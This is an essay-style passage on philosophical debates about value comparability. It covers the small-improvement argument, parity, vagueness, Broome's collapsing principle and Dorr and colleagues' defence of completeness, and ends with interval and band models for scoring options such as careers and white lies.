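*Hard Choices* calls the principle behind step 4 the Substitutability of Equality. Under this principle, if two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this entails a form of transitivity: if one option is better than a second, and the second and third are equally good, then the first is better than the third.

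Messerli and Reuter, who gave people hard cases of this kind in an experiment, suggested that the argument doesn't need transitivity. On their version, ordinary logic lets us swap *x* for *y* whenever *x* = *y*. But here "=" means "equally good", not "identical". Two careers might be equally good and differ in almost every detail, so the swap needs its own justification.

Raleigh's main point is that the argument also runs in reverse. Someone who is sure of completeness can accept premises 1 to 3, conclude that the two original careers are equally good because neither is better, and therefore reject transitivity. The experiment cannot settle whether to reject completeness or transitivity. Chang cites it as evidence that people make the judgments in the premises, while Raleigh says it suggests that most people violate transitivity. De Sousa had already remarked that the woman's preferences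 violate the transitivity of indifference if we count them as indifference, but he preferred to call the alternatives incomparable.

A good reason to side with de Sousa is that equally good options share a place in the ranking, so the higher-paid legal career cannot be both above that place and level with it. Raleigh would answer that this is an independent argument for transitivity, which defenders of the small-improvement argument need to provide.

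A system that adds up scores to give each career a total, T, cannot satisfy all three premises, whether we give up completeness or transitivity. Premise 1 requires T(law) = T(music), and premise 2 requires T(higher-paid law) > T(law). It follows that T(higher-paid law) > T(music), so the system must count the higher-paid legal career as better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 3. A defender of single totals therefore has to show that at least one premise is mistaken.

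### A slightly more sensitive friend

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the small-improvement argument to the strength of moral requirements, and it also works for the wedding guest. Suppose that lying about the speech is neither morally better nor morally worse than gently telling the truth. Now suppose the friend is a little more sensitive than the guest had thought, so the truth would spoil ten more minutes of the evening. This makes telling the truth slightly worse and leaves lying unchanged. If the two options had been equally good, lying would now be better. If it still isn't, the reasons for and against lying were not equally strong.

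If the extra ten minutes did make lying better than telling the truth, that would prove less, because the two options might have been equal before, or telling the truth might already have been close to being worse.

In a weighted sum, any change to one side's total breaks a tie. In the white lie example, raising one relevance score from 0.90 to 0.92 was enough. A guest who still sees no winner after the extra ten minutes disagrees with that structure, so changing the weights will not resolve the disagreement. The guest may instead be unsure which side is stronger, or "morally better" may be vague in this case. A defender of totals would probably give one of these explanations.

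### From Michelangelo to a very bad sculptor

If the small-improvement argument succeeds, the two careers are incommensurable. They could still be either incomparable or on a par. Chang argues that at least some such options are comparable, using Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, who is now a very bad sculptor. She supposes that Mozart is neither more creative than Michelangelo, less creative nor equally creative. Next she imagines a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly less accomplished in one respect of creativity, then another slightly less accomplished than that, and so on down to Talentlessi. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which in simplified form are:

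1. None of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is far more creative.
3. A line of possible sculptors connects Talentlessi with Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small amount in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the line, Mozart is also comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.
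5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. So a fourth relation holds between them.

The argument depends on premise 4. Chang calls its general version the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle: between two very different items, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". She thinks the principle has deep intuitive appeal. If there is some evaluative difference between a legal career and a career in hang gliding, it is hard to see how slightly changing one feature of one career could leave no evaluative difference between them, not even a zero difference.

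Chang relies on the principle about small differences instead of assuming that comparability is transitive. Assuming transitivity would shorten the argument to one line, since Talentlessi is comparable with both of the others. But that assumption is controversial, and the principle is meant to be easier to accept.

The same kind of chain argument applies to the guest's choice. Suppose again that neither lying nor telling the truth is better and that they are not equally good. If the distress that the truth would cause is reduced a moment at a time, the friend would eventually feel only slight disappointment. Telling the truth would then be clearly better, so the two options would be comparable. If no single moment of distress can make comparable options incomparable, lying and telling the truth were also comparable in the original case.

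### Where a small difference can matter

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Economists have often held that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. On that view, one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off. If we represent each state as a pair of numbers, your well-being and then mine, the states (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. But raising your well-being in the second from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change has turned incomparability into comparability. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance one respect against another.

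A second exception arises when small changes add up to something new. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary step by step from the median American income to $515,600, the average at the time for the richest one per cent of households. At some point the career gains a new value, membership of the upper class, so the careers on either side of that step differ in more than one respect. Chang replies that we can sometimes give the earlier careers a little of the new value too, or improve one career while worsening the other. The argument also needs only one case without this problem, and she thinks the sculptor example is one.

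Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, thinks that the trouble is more general. He considers three careers with points for salary and working environment:

| Career | Salary | Working environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Career C is worse than B in both salary and environment, so we can compare them without weighing one against the other. Raising C's salary one point at a time turns it into A. Once the salary passes 5, the career pays better than B but B still has the better environment, so we have to weigh salary against environment to compare them. People disagree about whether we can do that for A and B, and the easy comparison between C and B is no evidence that we can.

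Under Chang's restriction, she could start from a career that pays slightly more than B but has a much worse environment. Boot replies that if the difference in pay is a few cents, we reach a verdict by ignoring it rather than weighing it. He calls the inference from such cases the "insignificant amount fallacy". The guest's chain is open to the same objection, since nobody needs to weigh a very slight disappointment against a lie.

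Cases in the middle are more favourable to Chang. A doctor who hides a treatable tumour spares the patient an afternoon of real fear. We judge the lie wrong while accepting that the fear matters, which looks like weighing. Boot also anticipates this, and suggests that a significant difference may become insignificant beside a far larger one. People who believe in incomparability can then accept the verdict about the doctor and still deny that any verdict exists where the two sides are closer. This position seems coherent, and the chain of small steps doesn't refute it.

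Boot also observes that somewhere along the chain, a choice with one rational answer becomes a choice in which either answer is rational. Some philosophers regard that change as a sign of incomparability, but it is weak evidence against parity because either answer would also be rational if the options were on a par.

### The chain as a heap

Elson compares the chaining argument with a familiar bad argument about money. Someone with £1 is not rich. If someone is not rich, one more pound will not make them rich. So someone with a million pounds is not rich. The second premise is attractive only because "rich" has no sharp boundary, and Elson suspects the premise about neighbouring sculptors is attractive for the same reason.

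Chang noticed the resemblance and gave two quick replies. First, a good argument can have the same form. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so we can reach any whole number by small steps without a mistake. Second, "comparable", unlike "rich" or "bald", doesn't seem to come in degrees. She did not claim that these replies settle the matter, and she spends most of her defence arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

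Elson replies that the vagueness could instead lie in the boundary between being worse than Mozart and being incomparable with him. Suppose that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart and Talentlessi is definitely worse. For some sculptors in between, it may be unclear which description applies. The incomparable sculptors are then not borderline cases of anything, just as a large heap is not a borderline case. On this view, we would expect premise 4 to sound right at every step even though the conclusion is false.

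Chang also argued that "comparable" could be indeterminate only if comparability included some relation beyond the standard three, which would concede that parity is possible. Her argument works where "better", "worse" and "equal" all definitely don't apply, but not at Elson's blurred boundary, where it is unclear whether "worse" applies.

Elson then offers a dilemma. If the boundary between comparable and incomparable sculptors is vague, the chain may be a heap paradox, and nobody has shown that it is not. If the boundary is sharp, one small step does make the difference, and premise 4 contradicts the view it is supposed to refute. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises a similar worry about begging the question and adds that the principle leaves very little room for incomparability. Chang can point to the states of well-being as incomparable items her principle allows, but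 those depend on a special rule that forbids weighing, so someone who thinks ordinary careers are incomparable still has no reason to accept the principle.

Elson allows that parity may be real, and even that the chain may not be a fallacy. We know that the argument about the rich man has gone wrong because we know that a millionaire is rich. We have no such certainty that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, so the chain doesn't settle whether they are on a par. The small-improvement argument is unaffected, since its conclusion leaves open whether options outside the three standard relations are comparable.

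### What parity adds

Someone who calls two careers on a par claims not only that neither is better and they are not equal, but also that some evaluative difference holds between them. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang explains that items on a par are typically very different but "in the same neighbourhood" of value. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are both creative geniuses. We might also rank the differences between items, and judge that Mozart and Michelangelo differ less in creativity than Mozart and the untalented artist Talentlessi do. If Mozart and Michelangelo were incomparable, there would be no evaluative difference between them to rank.

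Parity is symmetric, so if one career is on a par with another, the second is on a par with the first. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity is also not transitive, as Raz's example shows if we treat his legal and musical careers as on a par. The original legal career is on a par with the musical one, and the musical one is on a par with the higher-paid legal career, but the higher-paid legal career is better than the original.

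Erik Carlson, who has proposed a definition of parity in terms of the standard relations, doubts that a difference in value can have a size but no direction. The distance between two towns has a size and no direction, but it corresponds to a difference in degree of some property only if we pick a property, such as how far north a town is, and that difference does have a direction. Chang could say that items on a par differ in the quality of their value and not its quantity. Carlson replies that value would then have two dimensions, with "better", "worse" and "equal" concerning quantity and parity concerning quality. Chang does give quality a role, but she thinks that quality and quantity together determine how good something is overall, so she would reject that division.

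Boot thinks the question matters less than it seems, because parity and incomparability have the same practical consequences. In both cases neither option is better, so choosing either is rationally permitted and neither choice is required. For Chang the difference is that reasoning yields a conclusion about options on a par but none about incomparable ones. Someone who agrees with Boot can accept the small-improvement argument without deciding whether parity is a fourth relation.

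### Rough and imprecise equality

Parfit reached a similar idea before Chang. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked whether one of Proust and Keats must be the greater writer, or both exactly equally great. He thought such precision was impossible, even in principle, and called their comparability "rough". Two years later, the philosopher James Griffin proposed "rough equality". Two things are roughly equal if neither is worse and something could be better than one of them without being better than the other. The difference between them may not be small, and the choice may be important.

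In *Isaiah Berlin* (1991), Parfit used the phrase "imprecise equality" for the same relation. John Gray had read Berlin as holding that works from different traditions cannot be compared. Parfit replied that such works may lack a common scale and still be of broadly similar quality.

In his later work, Parfit attributed the confusion to picturing values as points on a line, where one point must be further along than another unless they coincide. He thought this picture doesn't fit very different things, so five minutes of ecstasy could not be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. He also denied that the imprecision comes from vague words or ignorance, writing that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

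Chang reports that Parfit sometimes listed six relations in conversation: better, worse and equal, each in a precise and an imprecise form. She takes this as an attempt to keep the three familiar relations and allow a rough form of each, and she argues that it cannot work for equality. Something imprecisely better is still better, but imprecisely equal things are not equal. Equality is transitive, and Parfit's example of two poets and a novelist shows that imprecise equality is not. The First Poet is imprecisely equal to the Novelist, the Novelist may be imprecisely equal to the Second Poet, and the Second Poet is better than the First. Chang concludes that Parfit had found the fourth relation and given it a misleading name.

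On another reading of rough equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Chang, calling the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal means that one is better, but by an amount no one could specify. This does not fit Parfit's example, which assumes that neither is worse. Chang at first thought that Griffin's rough equality was much the same as parity, but later suspected that he meant some kind of indeterminacy. The encyclopedia lists Griffin among those who explain hard comparisons by vagueness.

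Chang also disagrees with Parfit's view that very different things cannot be precisely equal. She compares a coffee with a splash of whiskey and a coffee with chocolate, which are enjoyable in quite different ways. If enjoyment is fairly crude, any noticeable improvement to one might make it more enjoyable than the other, in which case the two were equally enjoyable before the improvement. The same could be true of two policies, one of which achieves a little more equality and the other a little more well-being. So the difference in kind between honesty and kindness does not show that the guest's options are on a par, since they might be equally good.

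## Ignorance, vagueness or full comparability as rival explanations

The small-improvement argument starts from someone's judgment that neither of two careers is better, and treats it as a fact about the careers. Critics resist this step in different ways. Some think that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but that nobody can tell which. Others think that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. A few argue that words such as "better" and "funnier" always allow a ranking, as a matter of logic. All deny that Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist is a reason to add a fourth relation to better, worse and equal.

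### A ranking that nobody can see

Two large jars of sweets look about equally full, and nobody can tell which holds more. Someone adds a sweet to the left-hand jar, and people still can't tell. Nobody would conclude that the jars stand in a fourth relation, other than more, fewer or equal, because a difference of one sweet is too small to see through the glass.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Forrester (2022) for the view that options are comparable and appear incommensurable only because of limits on what we can know. With more knowledge we might be able to rank them and even measure how far apart they are, though we may never be able to get that knowledge in practice. If this view is right, someone who says that the higher-paid legal career is not better than the musical one should say only that they can't see that it is better. The small-improvement argument needs the stronger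 claim that it is not better.

The legal philosopher Donald Regan (1997) also defended comparability. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), he appealed to the requirements of practical reason, and only for "good" in the sense used by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Such an argument might start from the premise that people who choose for a reason must be able to regard their choice as at least as good as the alternative. Since people do choose careers for reasons, the careers would have to be comparable even when the chooser can't say how they compare. The premise is the weak point, because someone can take up the clarinet out of love for music, which is a good reason, without believing that music is at least as good a career as law.

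The comparison with the jars is also open to question, because we can find out which jar holds more by counting. Andersson and Herlitz deny that Sartre's pupil has any similar method, since studying the alternatives or asking experts would not show whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent. Even if he had known exactly what would happen if he went or stayed, the choice would still have been hard.

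A defender of the ignorance view can reply that people do not know how much each duty weighs and may be unable to find out. This reply is consistent, but the defender still has to explain what makes one weight the right one if no possible discovery would reveal it.

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries but nobody can know where they lie. At some point, a single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald. If "better" is like this, there may be one cent of salary that makes the legal career better than the musical one. Dorr and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Edmund Flanigan and John Halstead argue that options must be comparable if epistemicism is true. Many people find it hard to believe that "bald" has a hidden boundary, and a hidden boundary for "better" is no easier to believe in.

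### Borderline cases of "better"

Someone can accept that "bald" is vague without believing that it has a hidden boundary. Some men are bald and others are not, and for some in between, even an exact count of their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. If "better than" is vague too, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one, whereas if the two careers were incommensurable, it would be false.

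Many philosophers develop the vagueness explanation using supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine set out in 1975. A sharpening is one way of making a vague word precise while respecting its clear cases. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

Suppose lying about the wedding speech gains 10 units of kindness and loses 10 units of honesty, and the meaning of "morally better" leaves open whether a unit of kindness counts for 0.8 units of honesty, 1.2 units, or something in between. At 1.2, lying is better by 2. At 0.8, telling the truth is better by 2. If the friend turns out to be a little more sensitive, so that lying gains 11 units of kindness, lying is better by 3.2 at the higher rate, but telling the truth is still better by 1.2 at the lower one. So lying is not definitely better before or after the change, which is how small-improvement cases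 seem to people. Yet at every rate, one option is better or the two are equal, so it is definitely true that one of the standard relations holds, but not definite which one.

If this is right, defenders of the small-improvement argument have mistaken "not definitely better" for "not better". Ryan Wasserman, Justin Klocksiem and Johan Gustafsson have all objected that the argument fails to rule out this possibility. Andersson and Elson add that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness can account for hard cases, there is no need to introduce a new relation.

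Economy is a reason to be slow to accept parity, but it doesn't rule it out. A vague word could have borderline cases and also cases in which definitely none of the three standard relations holds, though John Broome has argued that this combination is impossible.

### Broome's collapsing argument

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome distinguishes two kinds of incommensurateness between options. In the soft kind, it is indefinite whether one option is better than the other. In the hard kind, it is definite that neither is better and that they are not equal. The small-improvement argument is supposed to establish the hard kind.

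In his main illustration, Broome compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to a bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange, and the bluish purple is definitely less red. For some colours in between, it is hard to say whether they are redder than the orange.

His argument that these middle colours cannot be hard cases relies on the collapsing principle, which he first proposed in the 1990s. Applied to colours, the principle is that if it is definitely false that the orange is redder than some other colour, but not definitely false that the other colour is redder than the orange, then the other colour is definitely redder. The reasoning is that nobody can maintain that the orange is redder, while there is something to be said for the claim that the other colour is, and this advantage should be enough to make the other colour redder.

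Suppose some middle colours are hard cases, meaning they are definitely neither redder than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red. Because "redder" is vague, there should be no sharp line between these colours and the ones above them that are definitely redder. So there must be borderline colours in between, which are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not redder. The orange is definitely not redder than any of these, so by the collapsing principle they are definitely redder than the orange, which contradicts their being borderline. The same reasoning rules out borderline colours at the lower end. Hard cases would therefore need sharp boundaries, which vague words don't have, so Broome concluded that there are no hard cases.

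Only one zone remains, where it is indefinite whether the colour is redder than the orange and equally indefinite whether the orange is redder than the colour. Neither has an advantage there, so the collapsing principle does not apply. If "better" behaves as "redder" does, the same argument would rule out both parity and incomparability.

### Counterexamples to the principle

Broome now accepts Elson's counterexample to the principle. Elson says that he prefers to spend his holidays in large countries. Any large country is better for him than any country that is not large, and size otherwise makes no difference. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

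Ireland is definitely not better than France as a holiday destination for Elson. But France might count as large, so it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. The two countries are equally good on any sharpening that makes France not large, so France must be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that China is definitely better than France, so France is definitely not large. The principle therefore yields a contradiction.

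Broome replies that Elson designed this preference to have an unusual feature, and that he knows of no more natural example. Dorr and colleagues offer one that uses the ordinary word "heavier". A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze and may be heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. Likewise, the original bronze and the crown together are definitely not lighter than the statue and may be heavier, so the principle implies that they are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some but not all of the crown, which is plainly false. Broome could answer that what counts as the statue is vague here, not the word "heavier". He could then restrict his principle to vague comparatives, but Elson's example would still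 count against it.

Carlson had already called the principle dubious and Broome's argument unconvincing in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Gustafsson published a further criticism in 2018. Broome thinks their counterexamples are less conclusive than Elson's but still effective.

Carlson and, later, Andersson and Herlitz noticed that Elson's example does not refute a weaker principle. The original principle implies that one thing is definitely better, while the weaker one implies only that it is definitely better or equally good. The weaker principle would still rule out hard cases. Broome does not rely on it, because he sees no independent reason to believe it once the original has failed. The collapsing argument is therefore no longer a proof, but he still thinks that the principle may hold in common cases, which would be some evidence against parity.

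His second argument is about gradation. If the colours in the middle zone are borderline cases, then as we move towards pure red, more and more sharpenings make the colour redder than the orange, so the case for calling it redder becomes steadily stronger. In a zone of hard cases, by contrast, every colour is definitely not redder than the orange, and a purple near the top of the zone is no closer to being redder than the orange than a purple near the bottom is. This seems wrong for both colours and careers. Raising the lawyer's salary ought to bring the legal career closer to being better than the musical one.

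Broome calls this evidence inconclusive because a defender of hard cases might find another source of gradation. Chang has one, since she thinks we can sometimes rank the differences between items. She could say that each rise in salary changes how the legal career differs from the musical one, but she would need to explain how a difference without a direction gets closer to having one.

### What a stipulation leaves open

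Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022) argues that hard cases are not borderline cases, because we can't settle them in the same way. When it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing further to find out. But if someone choosing between investment banking and interior design stipulates that banking is the better career, how the two careers compare is just as open as before. Chang calls what is left unresolved "resolutional remainder" and thinks that vagueness cannot explain it.

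Her argument does not depend on the vagueness being in our language. Some philosophers believe that the world itself can be vague. On their view, it may be indefinite whether a water droplet is part of a cloud, however carefully we define "cloud". Chang thinks we can settle such cases by stipulation too.

One reply is that the remainder is only a feeling. Careers matter a great deal, other sensible people would have decided differently, and people are naturally uneasy about arbitrary decisions. Chang answers with a case in which little is at stake, where a primary school teacher compares two very different finger paintings by Timmy and Tommy. The teacher can stipulate that Timmy's is more beautiful, perhaps because Tommy won a prize last week, but Chang claims that this leaves open which painting is more beautiful, however the teacher feels about it.

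Another reply is that evaluative vagueness is special, and arbitrary stipulation never settles it. Chang responds that vagueness itself would then no longer explain why hard cases are hard. She accepts that evaluative words can be vague. If someone adds drops of Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement, there is no exact drop at which it stops smelling disgusting, and we may draw the line where we like. But she thinks this kind of vagueness arises mostly between very similar things, and banking and interior design are very different.

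Dorr and colleagues challenge the contrast with a series of careers that slowly improves, alternating between two professions. Someone who believes in parity will be inclined to say of each neighbouring pair that neither career is better, and to deny that one is good while the other is not. But if no neighbours differ in this way, the best career in the series is good only if the worst one is, which is absurd. So "good career" is vague, and the judgments about it look very much like the judgments about "better". Dorr and colleagues find it implausible that disagreements about one term are substantive while disagreements about the other are merely verbal.

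In the wedding guest's case, I think stipulating that the lie counts as "cruel" or "harmless" would not end an argument about whether it was, even if both words are vague. If so, resolutional remainder is common among evaluative words and does not distinguish hard comparisons from borderline cases. Chang could repeat that vagueness then has no explanatory role, but it would still explain why a small improvement does not settle the comparison, even if something else explains why people keep asking the question.

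Chang's other objection concerns a series of choices. Suppose that in a hard case a person may always stipulate that either option is better and choose it. Someone stipulates that interior design is better than banking and gives up a banking job. They are then offered the same banking job without the year-end bonus, stipulate that this is better than interior design, and take it. They end up with a worse job than the one they gave up, which Chang calls "normative leakage". Defenders of vagueness can avoid this result because no single sharpening makes both stipulations true. If interior design is better than banking with a bonus, it is also better than banking without one.

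Chang counts this against vagueness, because she thinks it imposes a feature that hard cases do not and should not have. Broome treats the protection as an advantage of his view. Neither can use the example to persuade the other without first settling whether the person has gone wrong.

### Completeness as a matter of logic

Dorr and colleagues go further than Broome and defend completeness for every comparative in natural language, including "better", "healthier" and "funnier". Applied to "better", their thesis, which they call Comparability, is that if two things are each at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other. The condition excludes noncomparable things, to which "better" doesn't apply. Linguists who study comparatives generally take the thesis for granted, but many philosophers reject it.

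Their first argument appeals to inferences that everybody makes. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we infer that Kyle's is better. If Taylor's is no better than Kyle's, we infer that Kyle's is at least as good. These inferences seem valid for any comparative, even an invented one. But if the two papers were incommensurable, the first inference would fail, because Taylor's wouldn't be as good as Kyle's and Kyle's wouldn't be better. People don't reason this way about every relation. For example, nobody infers that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

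An opponent might say that people who compare two papers take it for granted that they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences containing "might". Someone who says "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" takes it for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari, and we can object if he hasn't. Someone who says "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" doesn't seem to take anything similar for granted. It would be bizarre to object that the speaker had no right to assume that one paper was at least as good as the other. The opponent's explanation would also be a problem for the small-improvement argument. The argument's premises use "better", so anyone who asserted them would be taking for granted that its conclusion was false.

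Their second argument uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that a clarinettist's career and a slightly better-paid version of it are both incommensurable with some legal career. If this is possible at all, it should be possible when the extra pay makes the difference between a career that is not good and one that is. The legal career must be either good or not good. If it is good, it is better than the original clarinettist's career. If it is not, the better-paid clarinettist's career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the two, which contradicts the assumption.

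Someone who believes in incommensurability could allow an exception at that point. A salary, say $60,000, might form a bottleneck, so that no legal career is incommensurable both with a musical career that pays slightly more than that and with one that pays slightly less. Dorr and colleagues reply that the reasons for finding careers hard to compare are the same on both sides of the bottleneck. One bottleneck would also not be enough, because similar principles hold for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best". Each would need its own bottleneck, which would leave hardly any room for incommensurable careers.

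The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Gustafsson (2020) did so for "good" because the principle conflicts with incomparability. Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, also respond to the arguments from this principle and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. The drawback of rejecting it is that a good career may then fail to be better than one that isn't good. This is less strange if the musical career only just counts as good and the legal career only just misses, for quite different reasons. The principle may seem obvious because we usually think of cases in which the good career is far ahead. Dorr and colleagues answer that it seems just as obvious as a general claim, for example that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't.

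Dorr and colleagues still have to explain why hard cases look like failures of completeness, and here they agree with Broome. People say that neither of the comedians George Carlin and Richard Pryor was funnier than the other, and that they were not equally funny either. People also say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald but isn't not bald either. This means only that he is a borderline case, so nobody takes it as a refutation of logic. Dorr and colleagues read the remark about the comedians the same way. They also note that defenders of incommensurability tend to hedge, writing that we "might claim" that neither option is better, or that we "rationally judge" it.

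Dorr and colleagues also suspect that the small-improvement argument proves too much. In their example, the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee will have to read their writing samples. A critic objects that one CV would have been slightly better, and so better than the other, if the candidate had taught one more class, and asks whether the chair really means to claim such an exact balance. The objection is pedantic. Dorr and colleagues suggest that people often call things "equally good" when they are close enough for the purpose, and that mentioning a small improvement makes people apply a finer standard. This may explain some cases, but a defender of parity can say that the chair was speaking loosely and that the CVs were never exactly equal.

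The appeal to language is also limited because, as Dorr and colleagues allow, people can give a comparative word a technical meaning that breaks the rules. For example, logicians sometimes call one statement "stronger" than another when it entails the other, which leaves many pairs of statements unranked. Chang could say that what matters for choice is how the reasons for two options relate, whatever the word "better" requires. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2023), she traces the assumption that there are only three relations to a deeper one, that the normative domain is fundamentally like the nonnormative domain. But hard comparisons also arise outside values, as Broome's orange and purple show, so a theory that applies only to values would leave similar cases needing another explanation.

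In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use Comparability to argue for further controversial conclusions. They acknowledge that readers who find those conclusions unacceptable may treat them as more evidence against Comparability.

### What each view implies for a score

In the invented white-lie example, raising one relevance score from 0.90 to 0.92 gave lying a lead of 0.017. What that lead means depends on which view is right.

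| View | How lying and telling the truth compare | What a scoring system can aim for | What a lead of 0.017 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which | A true score, with an estimate of the error | Very little if the likely error is larger than the lead |
| Vagueness | One is better or they are equal on each sharpening, but none of these is definite | Several precise scorings, all admissible | Lying is definitely better only if it leads on all of them |
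| Parity | Comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | No single score is right | Nothing, because there is no ranking for it to match |
| Full comparability | One is better or they are equal, though it may be vague which | A single scale that is correct in principle | Lying is better if the scores follow the correct scale |

On the ignorance view, a moral score needs an error estimate, which is hard to obtain. A better thermometer can be used to estimate a thermometer's error, its distance from the true temperature, but nobody has a better instrument for the morality of white lies. Comparing scores with human verdicts measures how far a system departs from people's judgments, and if people are ignorant of the true ranking, their agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

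A designer who accepts vagueness has to decide which scorings are admissible, and the boundary between admissible and inadmissible scorings may also be vague. The earlier illustration used rates from 0.8 to 1.2, but nothing in the meaning of "morally better" would exclude 1.2001.

Full comparability does not give the designer a formula for scoring options. Dorr and colleagues argue that the options have an order, but they don't claim that honesty and kindness have a common unit. As the example of the sales pitches showed, a complete ranking need not come from adding up a score for each value. Dorr and colleagues also explain hard cases by vagueness, so a designer who agrees with them may believe in a single correct scale and still be unable to say which of several scales it is.

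## Score bands, intervals and sets of weights

A designer who cannot say which of several scales is correct could have the system give each option a range of scores, keep a separate score for each value, or apply several sets of weights at once. Such a representation is worth the added complexity only if it reproduces judgments that a single total cannot.

Raz's two careers, with a slightly improved version of each, provide a test. Let A be the legal career and A+ the same career with a higher salary. Let B be the musical career and B+ the same career with a few more solo concerts a year. A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B. But neither legal career is better than, worse than or equal to either musical one, so all four pairs of a legal and a musical career are incommensurable.

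The small-improvement argument needs only A, A+ and B to rule out a single total. Adding B+, which is B with a few extra concerts, also rules out two of the most obvious repairs. Anyone who thinks that a raise does not settle the choice has reason to think the same of the extra concerts.

### A band around the total

A system could keep its totals but use a band that leaves two options unranked when their totals differ by 1 or less. Suppose two legal careers, A and A+, score 0 and 1.2, and B scores 0.6. The system ranks A+ above A because they differ by 1.2, but it ranks B against neither because B is within 1 of both. The band therefore passes the small-improvement test.

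The system fails with B+. To rank above B, B+ needs a total above 1.6, which puts it more than 1.6 ahead of A, so the system must rank it above A as well. Changing the numbers doesn't help. One of the two original careers has a total at least as high as the other's, and its improved version must be more than 1 above it, and therefore more than 1 above the other original career too.

A band also leaves some clear cases undecided. If a raise adds 0.9 to the legal career's score and changes nothing else, the better-paid job is plainly better, but the gap falls inside the band. Bands make more sense for measurement noise, which can make any small difference unreliable. The difficulty of comparing law with music does not affect a comparison of two legal careers that differ only in salary.

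### An interval for each option

A band of 1 has the same effect as giving every option an interval that extends 0.5 either side of its total, and ranking two options only when their intervals don't overlap. Intervals of different widths can also represent cases that a band can't. Suppose the law firm raises its offer twice and neither raise settles the choice. With a band, the second raise puts the legal career more than 2 above the original one, and no total for the musical career is within 1 of both. With intervals, the three legal careers could have 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, and the musical career 0 to 10, which overlaps them all.

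The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a model of this kind in 2004. Gert started from the idea that one thing is better than another if rationality requires preferring it. People may reasonably want the same thing more or less strongly, so the model gives each option an interval of permissible strengths of preference. Under Gert's "Range Rule", one option is better than another only if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other.

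In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) illustrates the rule with an option whose interval is 10 to 40. It is better than an option with the interval 5 to 9, but not better than one with 5 to 30, because someone may prefer the first with strength 10 and the second with strength 30, or the reverse.

Intervals cannot represent the four careers, however wide or narrow we make them:

1. A+ is not better than B, so the low end of A+ is at most the high end of B.
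2. B+ is better than B, so the high end of B is below the low end of B+.
3. B+ is not better than A, so the low end of B+ is at most the high end of A.
4. A+ is better than A, so the high end of A is below the low end of A+.

Together these steps put the low end of A+ below itself, which is impossible.

Rabinowicz gives essentially this proof against Gert, using trips to Australia and South Africa that may each come with a $100 bonus. He credits the lesson to Sven Danielsson, who taught it to him in the 1970s. The Range Rule is too strict about small improvements. If permissible preferences for the plain trip to Australia run from 10 to 30, those for the trip with the bonus should run from about 11 to 31. But under the rule, the trip with the bonus is better only if its whole interval lies above 30.

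The model has trouble with other relations too. Two different options are equally good only if indifference between them is required, which means both intervals must be the same single point. And if two options were incomparable, one of them would need an empty interval, which would make it incomparable with everything else.

### Comparing both ends

An obvious correction is to call one option better when both ends of its interval are higher. The trip with the bonus, at 11 to 31, then beats the trip without it. The corrected rule can also represent the four careers, for example with these intervals:

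| Career | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| A+ | 1 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| B+ | 4 | 8 |

Each improved career is higher at both ends than the original. Each musical career has a higher low end and a lower high end than either legal career, so the rule does not rank the musical careers against the legal ones.

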